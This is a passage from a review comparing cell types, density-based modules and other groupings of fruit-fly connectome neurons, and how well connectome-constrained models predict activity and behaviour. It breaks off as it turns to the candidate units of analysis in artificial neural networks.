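*Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* divided the old MC61 type itself into three types, MeTu1 to MeTu3, partly because their axons end in different areas of the tubercle. Some boundaries between tiles therefore probably coincide with boundaries between types that were missing from the hemibrain catalogue. Other tile boundaries must fall within a type, because MeTu1 alone has more than 120 similar neurons on each side of the brain, far too many for one tile. When modules split a type, an analyst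 needs to check whether the type repeats across space or is actually several types.

Neither pattern would have been easy to recognise without type labels. The method for finding candidates depends on them, and so does much of the evidence that the small modules are real. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that a single module of three neurons could be noise, but they trust these because the same combination of types recurs. They describe the results of different grouping methods as complementary and don't claim that maximising density is better than the alternatives. In the fan-shaped body, the types identify the parts of the repeated circuit, and the modules show which individual neurons make up each copy.

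## Do other groupings of the wiring come closer to circuits?

Biologists use the word "circuit" for a set of neurons that do a job together, such as detecting motion or holding back egg-laying. The density-based modules of the hemibrain matched some of these sets and cut across others. Dense connection is only one clue to a circuit, and researchers have also grouped fly neurons by the routes signals could take and by the partners the neurons share. Some have grouped cell types instead of individual neurons.

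### Where a random walk lingers

Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024), in *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, kept the connections' directions, which Kunin and colleagues had discarded. They modelled the flow of information as a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly follows a randomly chosen outgoing connection from one neuron to the next. A module is a set of neurons in which the walker tends to stay for a long time.

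They used a program called Infomap, which looks for the shortest way to describe the walk. Each neuron needs a code name. If the graph has modules, neurons in different modules can reuse the same short names, much as different towns reuse street names, but the description then needs an extra name whenever the walker changes module. The average length per step is:

length = q × H(module names) + sum over modules of [p × H(names used inside the module)]

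Here q is the chance that a step takes the walker into another module, p is how often the description uses a given module's list of names, and H is the Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per name. Smaller modules allow shorter names, but the walker leaves them more often, so the shortest description balances the length of the names against how often the walker changes modules.

The network contained 32,272 neurons from FlyWire's central brain and 849,981 connections of at least five synapses. Every connection counted equally, so the walker was as likely to follow one with 5 synapses as one with 500. Infomap found 67 modules, and the team studied the 21 in which the walker spent more than 1% of its time. These 21 contain 90% of the neurons and average nearly 1,400 neurons each, far more than most cell types.

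Many of the modules extend across large parts of the brain. Their agreement with 21 clusters based only on neuron location was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. So location explains some of the grouping, but much of it must come from something else.

The most striking result is that the modules are symmetric between left and right. When the team reflected each module across the midline and looked for the module closest to the reflection, fifteen modules matched themselves and the other six formed three mirror-image pairs. The two modules in each pair also connect to the rest of the network in nearly the same way, once left and right are swapped. Infomap had no information about location, so this symmetry is good evidence that the modules reflect the wiring rather than accidents of the search. It is weaker evidence that the modules are circuits, because most fly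 neurons have a counterpart on the other side, so any method that responds to the wiring should give roughly symmetric groups.

A second brain would be a better test of these groupings. *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes* (Ódor, Papp and Deco, 2025) reports similar modularity scores for the hemibrain (about 0.61) and FlyWire (about 0.65), but partitions with similar scores can still group different neurons.

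Grindrod and colleagues left the comparison with biological labels to future work. Their symmetry result suggests that a type with one neuron on each side could fit inside one of the fifteen symmetric modules, but that a mirror-image pair of modules would usually split the two neurons between them.

The team also ranked the modules by the direction of the connections between them, from "broadcasters", which mostly send, to "integrators", which mostly receive. The ranking was clearer than in networks with randomised directions. An undirected partition can't provide such an order. Still, a random walk is a poor model of a neural signal, because a real neuron affects all its targets at once and may inhibit them.

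### A model that can find either pattern

Modularity and Infomap find groups with more links inside than outside, so they can't show whether a brain is mostly organised that way. Betzel, Puxeddu and Seguin (2024), in *Hierarchical communities in the larval Drosophila connectome*, instead used a block model, which can also find groups that connect mainly to other groups. Their nested version grouped neurons into blocks and then grouped the blocks. They fitted it to 2,952 neurons and 110,677 connections in the larva, drew 10,000 good partitions and combined them into a consensus with seven levels. The coarsest level has 2 groups, the fourth has 10 and the finest has 77.

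They then compared the density of connections inside each group in a pair with the density between the two groups. A pair is assortative if both groups are denser inside than the connections between them, core-periphery if only one is, and disassortative if neither is. They classed 94% of pairs as assortative, 4% as core-periphery and 2% as disassortative.

The 94% mainly shows that most groups are barely connected to most others. Although the method was free to find other patterns, the figure is weaker support for density-based modules than it seems, because it counts pairs of groups. Suppose one of the 77 groups consists of parallel neurons, which make 1% of their possible connections with one another, 10% of those with a target group and none with the other 75 groups. As long as those 75 have some internal connections, the group is assortative in 75 of its 76 pairs, even though its main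 connection is to its target. The stricter score in the earlier study by Betzel, Medaglia and Bassett would count its link to the target against it.

The groups match what biologists know about the larva. At the fourth level, one group contains many neurons for proprioception, the sense of body position, another is rich in neurons that respond to harmful stimuli and vibration, and a third is rich in Kenyon cells and mushroom body output neurons. Because neighbouring neurons often share both connections and functions, Betzel and colleagues compared these overlaps with shuffled labels that kept the spatial pattern of the real ones. Some groups mix several senses, such as vision and taste. The groups average about 295 neurons each, which makes them much coarser than cell types.

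The hubs, which are the neurons with the most connections, fit the groups less well. They are mostly interneurons and form a "rich club", whose members connect to one another more than they do in 1,000 randomised networks. Though densely connected, the club's members are spread across eight of the ten groups, with most of them in four. Betzel and colleagues suggest that some neurons may belong to several dense groups at once. If so, any method that puts each neuron in exactly one group will misrepresent those neurons.

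The model also reproduces patterns in the shortest paths between neurons. In the real network, the shortest path from one neuron to another typically starts with links inside the first neuron's group, crosses between groups, and ends with links inside the second neuron's group. Paths from Kenyon cells are an exception because they leave the group almost immediately. The same patterns appeared in 100 random networks generated from the fitted model, including the differences between classes of neuron. So the groups and each neuron's approximate number of connections hold enough information to reproduce these patterns. It is less clear whether this is the information an analyst should keep, since signals in a brain need not take the shortest path.

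### Neurons with similar partners

Spectral embedding is a way to group neurons by their partners without first naming any types. It turns each neuron into a point, so that neurons with similar connections lie close together:

1. Write the wiring as a table, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving neuron.
2. Find the few patterns of outputs and inputs that best reproduce the table, using a standard method called singular value decomposition.
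3. Score each neuron by how strongly its outputs and inputs follow each pattern, and use the scores as coordinates.
4. Look for clusters among the points.

If a block model had generated the graph, this procedure would recover the model's groups, given enough neurons. Priebe, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Semiparametric spectral modeling of the Drosophila connectome*, applied it to 213 neurons in the right mushroom body of a larva. They kept three patterns of outputs and three of inputs, then chose the number of clusters with a score that penalises extra ones. It chose six:

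| Known class | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 | Cluster 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells | 25 | 57 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Modulatory input neurons | 0 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| Projection neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 61 | 0 |

Three of the four classes each make up almost all of one cluster. Two of these, the projection neurons and the modulatory input neurons, have no connections within their own class in this dataset, so maximising modularity could not have returned either as a module. However, the rows are broad classes, so a cluster of 61 projection neurons is closer to the "class" level of the adult hierarchy than to a type like the DA1 lPN.

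The Kenyon cells are spread across four clusters, which follow the cells' age. Researchers estimate a Kenyon cell's age from its claws, the branch endings that receive input from projection neurons. Of the 25 cells in cluster 1, 15 have a single claw, which marks the oldest cells. All 18 in clusters 4 and 5 have none, which marks the youngest. Priebe and colleagues did not use claw counts in the clustering, so the match with age is a useful check on the clusters, though not a fully independent one, because a neuron's claws partly determine its connections.

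Using fewer clusters does not keep the Kenyon cells together either. With four clusters, the method grouped nearly all the input and output neurons with 56 Kenyon cells, and still split the Kenyon cells across clusters. Priebe and colleagues concluded that Kenyon cells may vary continuously, and described them with a curve on which a cell's position corresponds to its age. Types and modules both need boundaries, so neither represents a continuum well.

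Winding and colleagues used spectral embedding to group the neurons of the whole larval brain into 93 cell types. They split the wiring into four graphs (axon to axon, axon to dendrite, dendrite to axon, and dendrite to dendrite) and embedded the neurons using all four. The clusters are nested, so an analyst can also use coarser groups. Although the team used no information about shape, neurons in the same cluster had an average NBLAST score of 0.80, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Shape and wiring aren't independent, since neurons can only connect where their branches meet, but the agreement makes it less likely that the clusters are artefacts.

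Many of these clusters also have strong internal connections, so in the larva, grouping by partners and grouping by density overlap more than the toy examples might suggest. Betzel and colleagues compared their block-model groups with some of Winding and colleagues' and found a moderate match. They also point out that Winding and colleagues' clustering used information about which side of the brain each neuron was on, so the 93 types did not come from the wiring graph alone.

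### Parallel routes into one neuron

Density-based modules may be most useful where cell types have names but no known function. Weber-Langstaff and colleagues faced this with most of the inputs to oviIN, a neuron that inhibits the neurons that command egg-laying. Mating reduces oviIN's input from two cell types, pC1a and pC1b, which releases the command neurons from inhibition. But only about 3% of the synapses onto oviIN come from the known egg-laying circuit.

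The team found 37 cell types that send more synapses to oviIN than to any other type, and 18 of these send at least 100. Such types are good candidates for dedicated routes into oviIN. They fall into several of the seven modules, which suggests that oviIN combines signals from distinct circuits. Neurons in different modules also tend to contact different branches of oviIN, although the algorithm was not given synapse locations.

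The modules separated the five pC1 types sensibly. Types pC1a and pC1b share a module with neurons that affect a female's willingness to mate, while pC1d and pC1e are in the module linked to aggression. But the modules also divided some types for no obvious reason. All four SMP007 neurons are on the right side of the brain, yet three fell into one module and the fourth into another. This split lacks the kind of repeated pattern that justified dividing a type in the fan-shaped body, so the fourth neuron could be a borderline case.

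One module contains the only neurons of the fly's daily clock that connect directly to oviIN. It also contains SMP520, a type that is one of oviIN's strong inputs and exchanges connections with some of the clock neurons. SMP520 might therefore carry information about the time of day, but Weber-Langstaff and colleagues are cautious about this because clock neurons are not among SMP520's strongest inputs. Each module contains between 111 and 199 types, so knowing what a few of them do isn't enough to establish what the whole module does.

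### Grouping the cell types themselves

Another approach is to build larger groups out of whole cell types, so that no type is split. Matsliah and colleagues did this for the 227 types of the optic lobe. They added up the synapse counts of all the cells in each type, measured the Jaccard distance between the types' profiles, and repeatedly merged the closest types. Cutting the resulting tree at a distance of 0.9 gave 16 clusters and left a few types on their own.

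That cut, at a Jaccard distance of 0.9, is permissive because the smaller counts need to add up to just a tenth of the larger ones. Two types in the same cluster may therefore have few partners in common, though they generally share more with each other than with types elsewhere in the tree.

Matsliah and colleagues then interpreted the clusters using what biologists already knew. They assigned four clusters to motion vision, including those with the T4 cells, two to object detection and three to colour vision. In object detection, T2 and T3 cells respond to small objects. They called the object and colour systems "hypothetical". All three systems depend on the researchers' judgement about which clusters belonged together and what to call them, as well as on the clustering.

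When the team drew the cell-type graph with a program that places strongly connected types close together, types from the same cluster also tended to end up near one another. So at this scale, types that share partners often connect strongly to each other, as types in a module do.

Bates and colleagues named their behaviour-centric modules in BANC for the members' shared association with a behaviour, but the members do not necessarily connect densely to one another. The neck is a good place to look for such groups because earlier experiments had established what some descending neurons do. A proposed group that includes several of these neurons is easier to check than one of uncharacterised types from the superior neuropils.

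### Circuits that can overlap

All the groupings above put each neuron in one group at a time. Pospisil and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, describe "eigencircuits", which can overlap. They treat the brain as a linear system, in which each neuron's next level of activity is a weighted sum of the current activity of its inputs. An eigenvector of the weights is a pattern of activity that keeps its shape from one step to the next:

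W × v = λ × v

W is the table of connection weights, v is the pattern, and λ is the factor by which the pattern grows or shrinks at each step. An eigencircuit consists of the neurons that contribute most to one such pattern. Patterns whose λ is larger in magnitude die away more slowly and so dominate the activity.

Suppose two neurons inhibit each other with a weight of −0.5. If one starts at 1 and the other at −1 (below its resting level), the next values are 0.5 and −0.5, so the pattern keeps its shape with λ = 0.5. If both start at 1, both move to −0.5, which is a second pattern with λ = −0.5. The same two neurons take part in both patterns, which a partition cannot represent. A method that ignores whether synapses are inhibitory would miss the difference between the two patterns.

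Eigencircuit analysis has its own bias, towards loops. In the two parallel chains, a1→b1→c1 and a2→b2→c2, activity leaves each chain after two steps and no pattern can sustain itself, so every eigenvalue λ is 0. A one-way pathway could therefore be essential to behaviour without contributing to any dominant pattern.

Pospisil and colleagues found that the dominant patterns in the fly brain involve relatively small sets of neurons, some of which match known circuits. Because synapse counts are only a rough guide to the strength of a connection, they propose to measure neurons' true effects on one another by stimulating neurons at random. They would use the connectome to narrow down which effects are possible.

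### Rivals, or two levels of one description?

The large hemibrain modules mostly contain whole cell types, and the optic-lobe clusters do so by construction, so types and these groups form a single hierarchy with types at the bottom. Smaller groups do not fit this hierarchy because they divide types. The modules of oviIN's inputs split the type SMP007, and the mirror-image flow modules probably separate the left and right members of many types.

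A table represents the visual system better than a hierarchy does. Each row is a cell type, and each column is one of the eye's repeated columns. An L1 cell belongs to one row and one column, and neither contains the other. As in the fan-shaped body, understanding the whole circuit requires both groupings.

Types and modules can lead researchers to different guesses about what an unfamiliar neuron does. Researchers who use types assume that the neuron resembles others with similar partners, as Matsliah and colleagues did for the optic lobe. Those who use modules assume that it works with the neurons it connects to most densely, as Weber-Langstaff and colleagues did for oviIN.

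The evidence so far doesn't show which assumption is more reliable. Most checks compare groups with facts researchers already knew, such as the responses of T2 and T3, the roles of the pC1 types or the ages of Kenyon cells. Agreement with those facts suggests that the groups aren't arbitrary. But each team checked its own groups against different facts, and a team that uses known neurons to name a group can't then count their presence in the group as a successful prediction.

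Researchers could make a fairer comparison by hiding the known functions of some well-studied types and predicting them from the other members of their groups. They could run this test on density-based modules and on clusters of similar types, keeping group sizes about equal because larger groups are more likely to include a relevant neuron by chance. They could also test new predictions in living flies. If the object system is real, its less familiar types should respond to small objects as T2 and T3 do. If SMP520 carries information about the time of day to oviIN, its activity should follow a daily rhythm, and silencing it should change when the fly lays her eggs.

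## Which unit has predicted neural activity and behaviour?

Grouping FlyWire's 131,811 neurons by type produces a graph of 8,453 nodes. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of nodes, so it falls from about 17 billion to 71 million. A 2026 review, *Connectomes*, calls this kind of classification critical for understanding nervous systems with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

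The cell-type graph keeps the total number of synapses from each type to every other type. It discards which members of one type connect to which members of another, where those members lie and how much they differ. Some predictions depend on this information. T4c neurons in the optic lobe, for example, respond to bright edges that move upwards. Each receives excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 cells in line with it and inhibition from Mi4 cells to one side. The cell-type graph lists all three types as inputs to T4c but omits the positions of their cells, and without these nothing in the wiring distinguishes upward motion from downward.

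### Neurons that share parameters by type

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, kept both cell types and positions. They modelled the fly's motion pathways with 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. They combined two partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, totalling 1,801 neurons, into one local wiring pattern and repeated it across 721 columns, so neurons of the same type in the model don't vary at random as real ones do.

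Each model neuron has a voltage, V, which changes as follows:

τ × dV/dt = −V + V_rest + light + sum over inputs of [α × sign × N × f(V of the sending neuron)]

The time constant, τ, sets how quickly the neuron responds, and V_rest is the voltage it returns to without input. Only photoreceptors receive light. N is the number of synapses, which depends on the two neurons' types and relative position. The sign is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, f sets negative voltages to 0, and α is the strength of a single synapse.

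N came from the connectome, and most of the signs came from gene expression data. Nobody had measured the other values, so the team used types to reduce the number of unknowns. All neurons of a type share τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another share α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five. Five from a Tm3 cell may be stronger or weaker than five from an Mi1 cell, because α can differ between the two types.

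This leaves 734 free parameters: 604 synapse strengths and two values for each of 65 types. One large type, CT1, counts twice because the model treats its parts in the medulla and the lobula separately. A network of the same size with unknown wiring and no types would have about 2.2 billion parameters. Sharing parameters within types and repeating the same input pattern across the eye reduce this to about 3 million. Allowing only connections between nearby columns, and only between types that connect in the fly, leaves about 55,000. Using synapse counts as relative strengths reduces the total to 734.

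Lappalainen and colleagues set these parameters by training the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image, from clips of the animated film *Sintel*. They used no recordings from neurons to set them. A second network, the decoder, converted the fly network's activity into these estimates. The decoder received activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly network had to make any comparison between moments. The team trained 50 versions of the network and compared the activity in these versions with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

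Many visual neurons respond more strongly either to brightening (ON cells) or to darkening (OFF cells). Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the modelled cell types. The median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32, and the model that did best at the motion task was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges, that T5 neurons detect moving dark edges, and that the main inputs to both don't prefer any direction of motion. In the models, as in experiments, fast excitation reached T4 before delayed inhibition from one side.

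However, the best group of models predicted the wrong response in Tm4 cells to a brief flash at a single facet of the eye. For T4c, the 50 models fell into three groups: one in which the neurons preferred upward motion, as they do in the fly, one in which they preferred downward motion, and one in which they had no preference. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, in that order, so the task only weakly favoured the correct preference. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) also warns that individual trained models can deviate from the known responses.

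### What did sharing by type contribute?

Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the analysis with some of the information removed. Models with the full wiring but random parameters still predicted the ON and OFF preferences accurately, so training contributed little to the score of 32 out of 32. These models did poorly on direction of motion, so that is the better test of the method.

Trained models given only the list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Adding the sign of each connection was enough to predict ON and OFF preferences. Predicting which neurons respond to a particular direction also required knowing which individual neurons connect, and predicting the direction itself required synapse counts. A cell-type graph alone was therefore not enough to predict direction preferences, which required each neuron's type and position.

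The team also tested coarser types. Giving the four T4 subtypes one set of parameters and the four T5 subtypes another did not make the models worse. These subtypes prefer different directions because they are wired differently, and sharing parameters presumably left that wiring unchanged. But when the team merged all 37 excitatory types into one, all 22 inhibitory types into another and the 4 mixed types into a third, the models performed as badly as those with random parameters.

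The second result shows that three kinds of neuron are too few, but not that cell types are the best way to divide neurons. With the same equation, three groups allow at most 15 free parameters, which may be too few for any grouping to succeed. A fairer control would sort the neurons into about as many arbitrary groups as there are cell types, or into modules, and train models with those groups in the same way.

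Comparisons with other kinds of network are also inconclusive. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of the same model, compares it with other model families but acknowledges that they differ from it in several ways at once, including shared parameters, learned time constants and the training schedule. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the wiring.

### One set of parameters for the whole brain

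Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model from 127,400 individual FlyWire neurons. Unlike the visual neurons above, these fire spikes. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. A spike raises or lowers each receiving neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. With the team's values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need many spikes in quick succession.

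The model's only free parameter is the strength of one synapse. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron, to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). With the real connection weights, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When the team shuffled the weights, they activated it in only 1 of 100 simulations.

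The model runs without cell types or modules, though Shiu and colleagues needed labels to know which neurons detect sugar and which one is MN9. Every neuron in the model has the same threshold and time constants, so biophysically the whole brain is one type. Although this is even coarser than the three-group version of the visual model, Shiu and colleagues' model made many correct predictions.

The difference probably lies in what each model had to predict. Direction selectivity depends on the relative timing of a neuron's inputs, which depends on time constants that vary between cell types. Whether sugar activates MN9 depends more on which neurons the signal reaches and whether they excite or inhibit their targets. The ON and OFF preferences fit this explanation, because the visual model predicted them well even with random parameters. How much cell types add to a model therefore depends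 on whether the question involves timing.

### Switching one type on or off

Researchers can test such predictions with split-GAL4 flies. GAL4 is a yeast protein that turns on any gene placed next to a particular DNA sequence. In a split-GAL4 fly, a different genetic switch controls each half of the protein, so only cells in which both switches are active make working GAL4. With well-chosen switches, nearly all of those cells belong to one type.

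Shiu and colleagues used split-GAL4 flies to activate 106 cell types in the suboesophageal zone, one at a time. The targeted cells made CsChrimson, a channel that opens in red light and excites the cell. The team mounted ten flies per cell type, shone a red laser on them and recorded whether they extended the proboscis within five seconds. The people scoring the flies didn't know which cell type they were activating. If any fly moved its proboscis, the team repeated the test on new flies and looked specifically for movement of the rostrum.

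In the model, the team made all the neurons of each type fire 50 times a second and checked whether MN9 responded. It did for 11 types, and 10 of these also moved the rostrum in living flies. Of the 95 types that didn't activate MN9 in the model, 4 moved the rostrum.

The model was therefore right about 101 of 106 types (95%). Only 14 types move the rostrum, so predicting no movement for every type would have been right about 92 of them (87%). The more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type.

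To silence a type, the team used GtACR1, a channel that shuts cells down in green light. They then offered thirsty flies water three times and counted how many extended the proboscis at least once. This table combines the results with comparisons to the team's earlier experiments on sugar:

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Known feeding types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating those types drives MN9 | 8 of 10 |
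| Types that flies need in order to respond to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Silencing the type reduces the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing the type doesn't reduce the response to water | 4 of 5 |
| Effect of activating each of 106 types | 101 of 106 |

Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106 activation tests, where the answer was usually "no effect", agreement was 84%, which is a better guide to how the model does on other kinds of tests.

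Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. When the team activated the neurons in flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar, but the response to strong sugar remained.

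The model also did well on a second circuit, for cleaning the antennae, which the team had not used to set the synapse strength. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to a neuron called aBN1, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that aBN1 would respond strongly only to the first group, and recordings from flies matched this prediction, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it. In the model, the difference is due to three inhibitory neurons that receive input from the second group, but nobody has yet silenced these neurons in a fly.

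These experiments tested a model of single neurons, but the interventions acted on whole cell types. When a type has several neurons, the experiments can't show whether one would have been enough. They support using single-neuron wiring for simulation, and treating the cell type as a unit that experimenters can control.

### Predicting vision by reading the wiring

*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) made predictions without running a simulation. Physiologists had recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20% of the more than 200 cell types within the optic lobe. Seung chose several that nobody had recorded, including Dm3p, Dm3q and Dm3v.

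All three Dm3 types receive their strongest input from Tm1 cells. Each facet of the eye has one Tm1 cell, which responds to an area about one facet wide. Seung mapped the positions on the eye of the Tm1 cells that provide input to each Dm3 cell, then averaged the maps for each type. The average map was typically about four times as long as wide, and its long axis followed a different axis of the hexagonal grid of facets for each type. He therefore predicted that each type responds best to lines or edges at one orientation.

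Dm3 cells connect mostly to Dm3 cells of other types and rarely to their own type. Since they are probably inhibitory, cells tuned to one orientation should suppress those tuned to the others, which would sharpen the response. Seung made similar predictions for three TmY types, which receive input from both Tm1 and Dm3 cells.

These predictions depend on having the right types. Merging the three Dm3 types would average their maps into something nearly round, and the predicted orientation preference would disappear. Merging the T4 subtypes did no harm in Lappalainen and colleagues' model because it changed only the parameters, whereas merging the Dm3 types would average their wiring. The predictions also depend on the cells' positions, since a graph of types can't show that a cell's inputs lie in a row.

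The cell type LC15 receives input from all three TmY types, which suggests that it should respond to bars at any orientation, and earlier recordings show that it does. This gives some support to one part of the analysis, but those recordings were available to Seung, so the analysis explains a known result here. The Dm3 predictions are a stronger test because no recordings existed, but no published experiment appears to have tested them yet. Individual cells of each type also vary, so the average map may fit some of them poorly.

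### How far does wiring fix activity?

Seung could not determine what another type, LC10e, does. It receives input from two TmY types with different preferred orientations. If it needs both inputs to fire, it could detect corners, but if either is enough, it responds to lines at either orientation. The answer depends on its firing threshold, which a connectome doesn't include.

Loops make this problem worse. In the earlier pair of neurons that inhibit each other with a weight of −0.5, any difference in activity halves at each step, so the pair returns to balance. If each connection has ten synapses, that weight means a strength of 0.05 per synapse. With the same wiring diagram but a strength of 0.15 per synapse, the weight would be −1.5, and even a small difference would grow by half at each step until something limited it.

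*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies how common such ambiguity is. According to the summary of the theory in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which one is right. In the visual model, for example, the versions with downward-preferring T4c neurons also had the ON and OFF preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 reversed, so selecting the versions that matched recordings from T4c also corrected Mi4 and Mi9.

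Cell types make this remedy more practical because, if neurons of a type share their parameters, recording from one T4c neuron provides information about hundreds of others. The members of a module may be quite different kinds of neuron, so a recording from one can't be generalised to the rest in the same way.

Sparse wiring also reduces the ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognize handwritten digits, then built copies with the same connections but unknown strengths and trained those on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.38 when 80% existed. When the copies also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. These results are encouraging for FlyWire, which has fewer than 0.1% of its possible connections,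 but the test networks had no loops.

Later work has extended both the trained and untrained approaches. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies the untrained approach to the brain and nerve cord together. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) concludes that the number and weight of connections govern the larval brain's overall response, while the exact wiring governs how it routes inputs. Studies that measure only the overall response may therefore fail to show why individual connections matter.

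*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gives each connection its own trainable strength instead of sharing strengths by cell type. The network learned tasks such as adding two small numbers. This shows that the wiring is flexible enough to support tasks flies don't perform, but it doesn't show how flies use that wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that networks with very different connections can learn the same task, so success at a task needs to be backed up by neural recordings.

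### Why modules have no comparable record

Researchers have tested cell types in many more experiments than modules, in large part because genetic tools can target particular types. Nern and colleagues describe how the wiring of T4 and T5 led to a decade of experiments on motion vision, which these tools helped make possible. Activating one of the modules among oviIN's inputs would require driver lines for more than 100 types, and many of those types may not have one.

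Simulations can have the same bias. The visual model has a separate parameter for each cell type and each of the 604 type-to-type connections but none for modules, so a researcher can easily change a single type or connection.

None of the studies that found modules in the hemibrain, FlyWire and the larva reports activating or silencing a whole module in a living fly. Pospisil and colleagues consider it unclear under what model of neural activity the hemibrain clusters would perform distinct computations. Their eigencircuits are better defined in this respect, since stimulating one should have little effect on neurons outside it. That prediction comes from a linear model, however, and they call for further experiments on how widely signals spread.

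Some useful tests wouldn't require new experiments on flies. Shiu and colleagues found 14 cell types that move the rostrum and 92 that don't. If modules correspond to circuits for behaviour, the 14 should fall into fewer modules than random sets of 14 drawn from the same 106 types. Researchers could repeat the test with clusters of types that share partners and see which grouping concentrates the 14 more strongly.

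Researchers could also use the whole-brain model to silence all the neurons in one module while stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons. The model is built from single neurons, so it isn't biased towards any grouping. If silencing a module had a specific effect on MN9, that module would be worth testing in flies. The simulation couldn't independently confirm the module, though, because both are derived from the same wiring.

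The evidence so far favours cell types over modules for both prediction and intervention. In the visual system, grouping neurons by type reduced a huge number of unknowns to a few hundred, and the resulting models matched recordings. Types are ahead on intervention largely because geneticists built tools for them.

### What the wiring leaves out

Shiu and colleagues couldn't identify gap junctions, the electrical links between neurons, in FlyWire's images, so their model leaves them out. Lappalainen and colleagues' model also omits them. Two neurons with a strong electrical link may therefore look unconnected.

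Connectomes also don't show receptors, which determine what a transmitter does to the receiving cell. R8 photoreceptors probably release both acetylcholine, which usually excites, and histamine, which inhibits. Lappalainen and colleagues treated R8's output as inhibitory if the receiving cell type was known to produce a histamine receptor, and as excitatory otherwise. They could do this only because other researchers had measured gene expression by cell type.

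For most of the brain, modellers have to make cruder assumptions. Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as inhibitory everywhere, although in flies it can also excite. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer inhibited feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the activation test rose from 1% to 16%.

Neuromodulators, including many neuropeptides, are harder to represent because they can change how cells respond over longer periods and act on cells without a direct synapse. For example, flies need the neuron type Usnea to extend the proboscis to sugar, and activating Usnea makes them extend it, but the model predicted neither effect. In Usnea neurons alone, Shiu and colleagues reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if the neurons were silent. Usnea may act through a neuropeptide that the connectome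 doesn't show.

In the whole-brain model, there is also no firing without stimulation, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. This may explain why the model fails for Phantom, an inhibitory type that triggers proboscis extension in flies. Phantom connects strongly to another inhibitory type, Scapula. If Scapula normally inhibits the feeding circuit, Phantom could release the circuit by silencing Scapula, but in the model Scapula is already silent.

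These gaps affect types and modules differently. Most central brain types are also defined by neurons' shape and descent, so a missing gap junction or a wrong sign is unlikely to change a neuron's type, though it can lead to wrong predictions about what that type does. Modules are defined by synaptic connections alone, so if gap junctions join many neurons that share few synapses, the algorithm may separate cells that work closely together.

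## What are the candidate units in an AI network?

In an artificial neural network, researchers can read the strength and sign of every connection and record every neuron's activity on any input, so they don't face the gaps that limit predictions from a fly's wiring diagram. They still disagree about which units to analyze. The main candidates are single neurons, features (directions in the network's activity that each stand for one property of the input) and clusters of neurons or features. A more recent proposal is to divide up the connections themselves.

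An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0. The function's output is the neuron's activation. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and to none in its own. A list of which neurons connect is therefore uninformative, and only the weights distinguish one neuron's connections from another's.

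Most language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running total for each token. When researchers speak of a transformer's neurons, they usually mean those in the MLPs.

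AI neurons lack many of the properties that biologists used to define fly cell types, such as shape and lineage. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) points out that reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't affect how well a network does its task, so a neuron's position in the layer doesn't mean anything either.

### Why one neuron can respond to several things

The neuron is the obvious unit because it is already a component of the architecture, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as a dense network approximating a much larger, sparser one.

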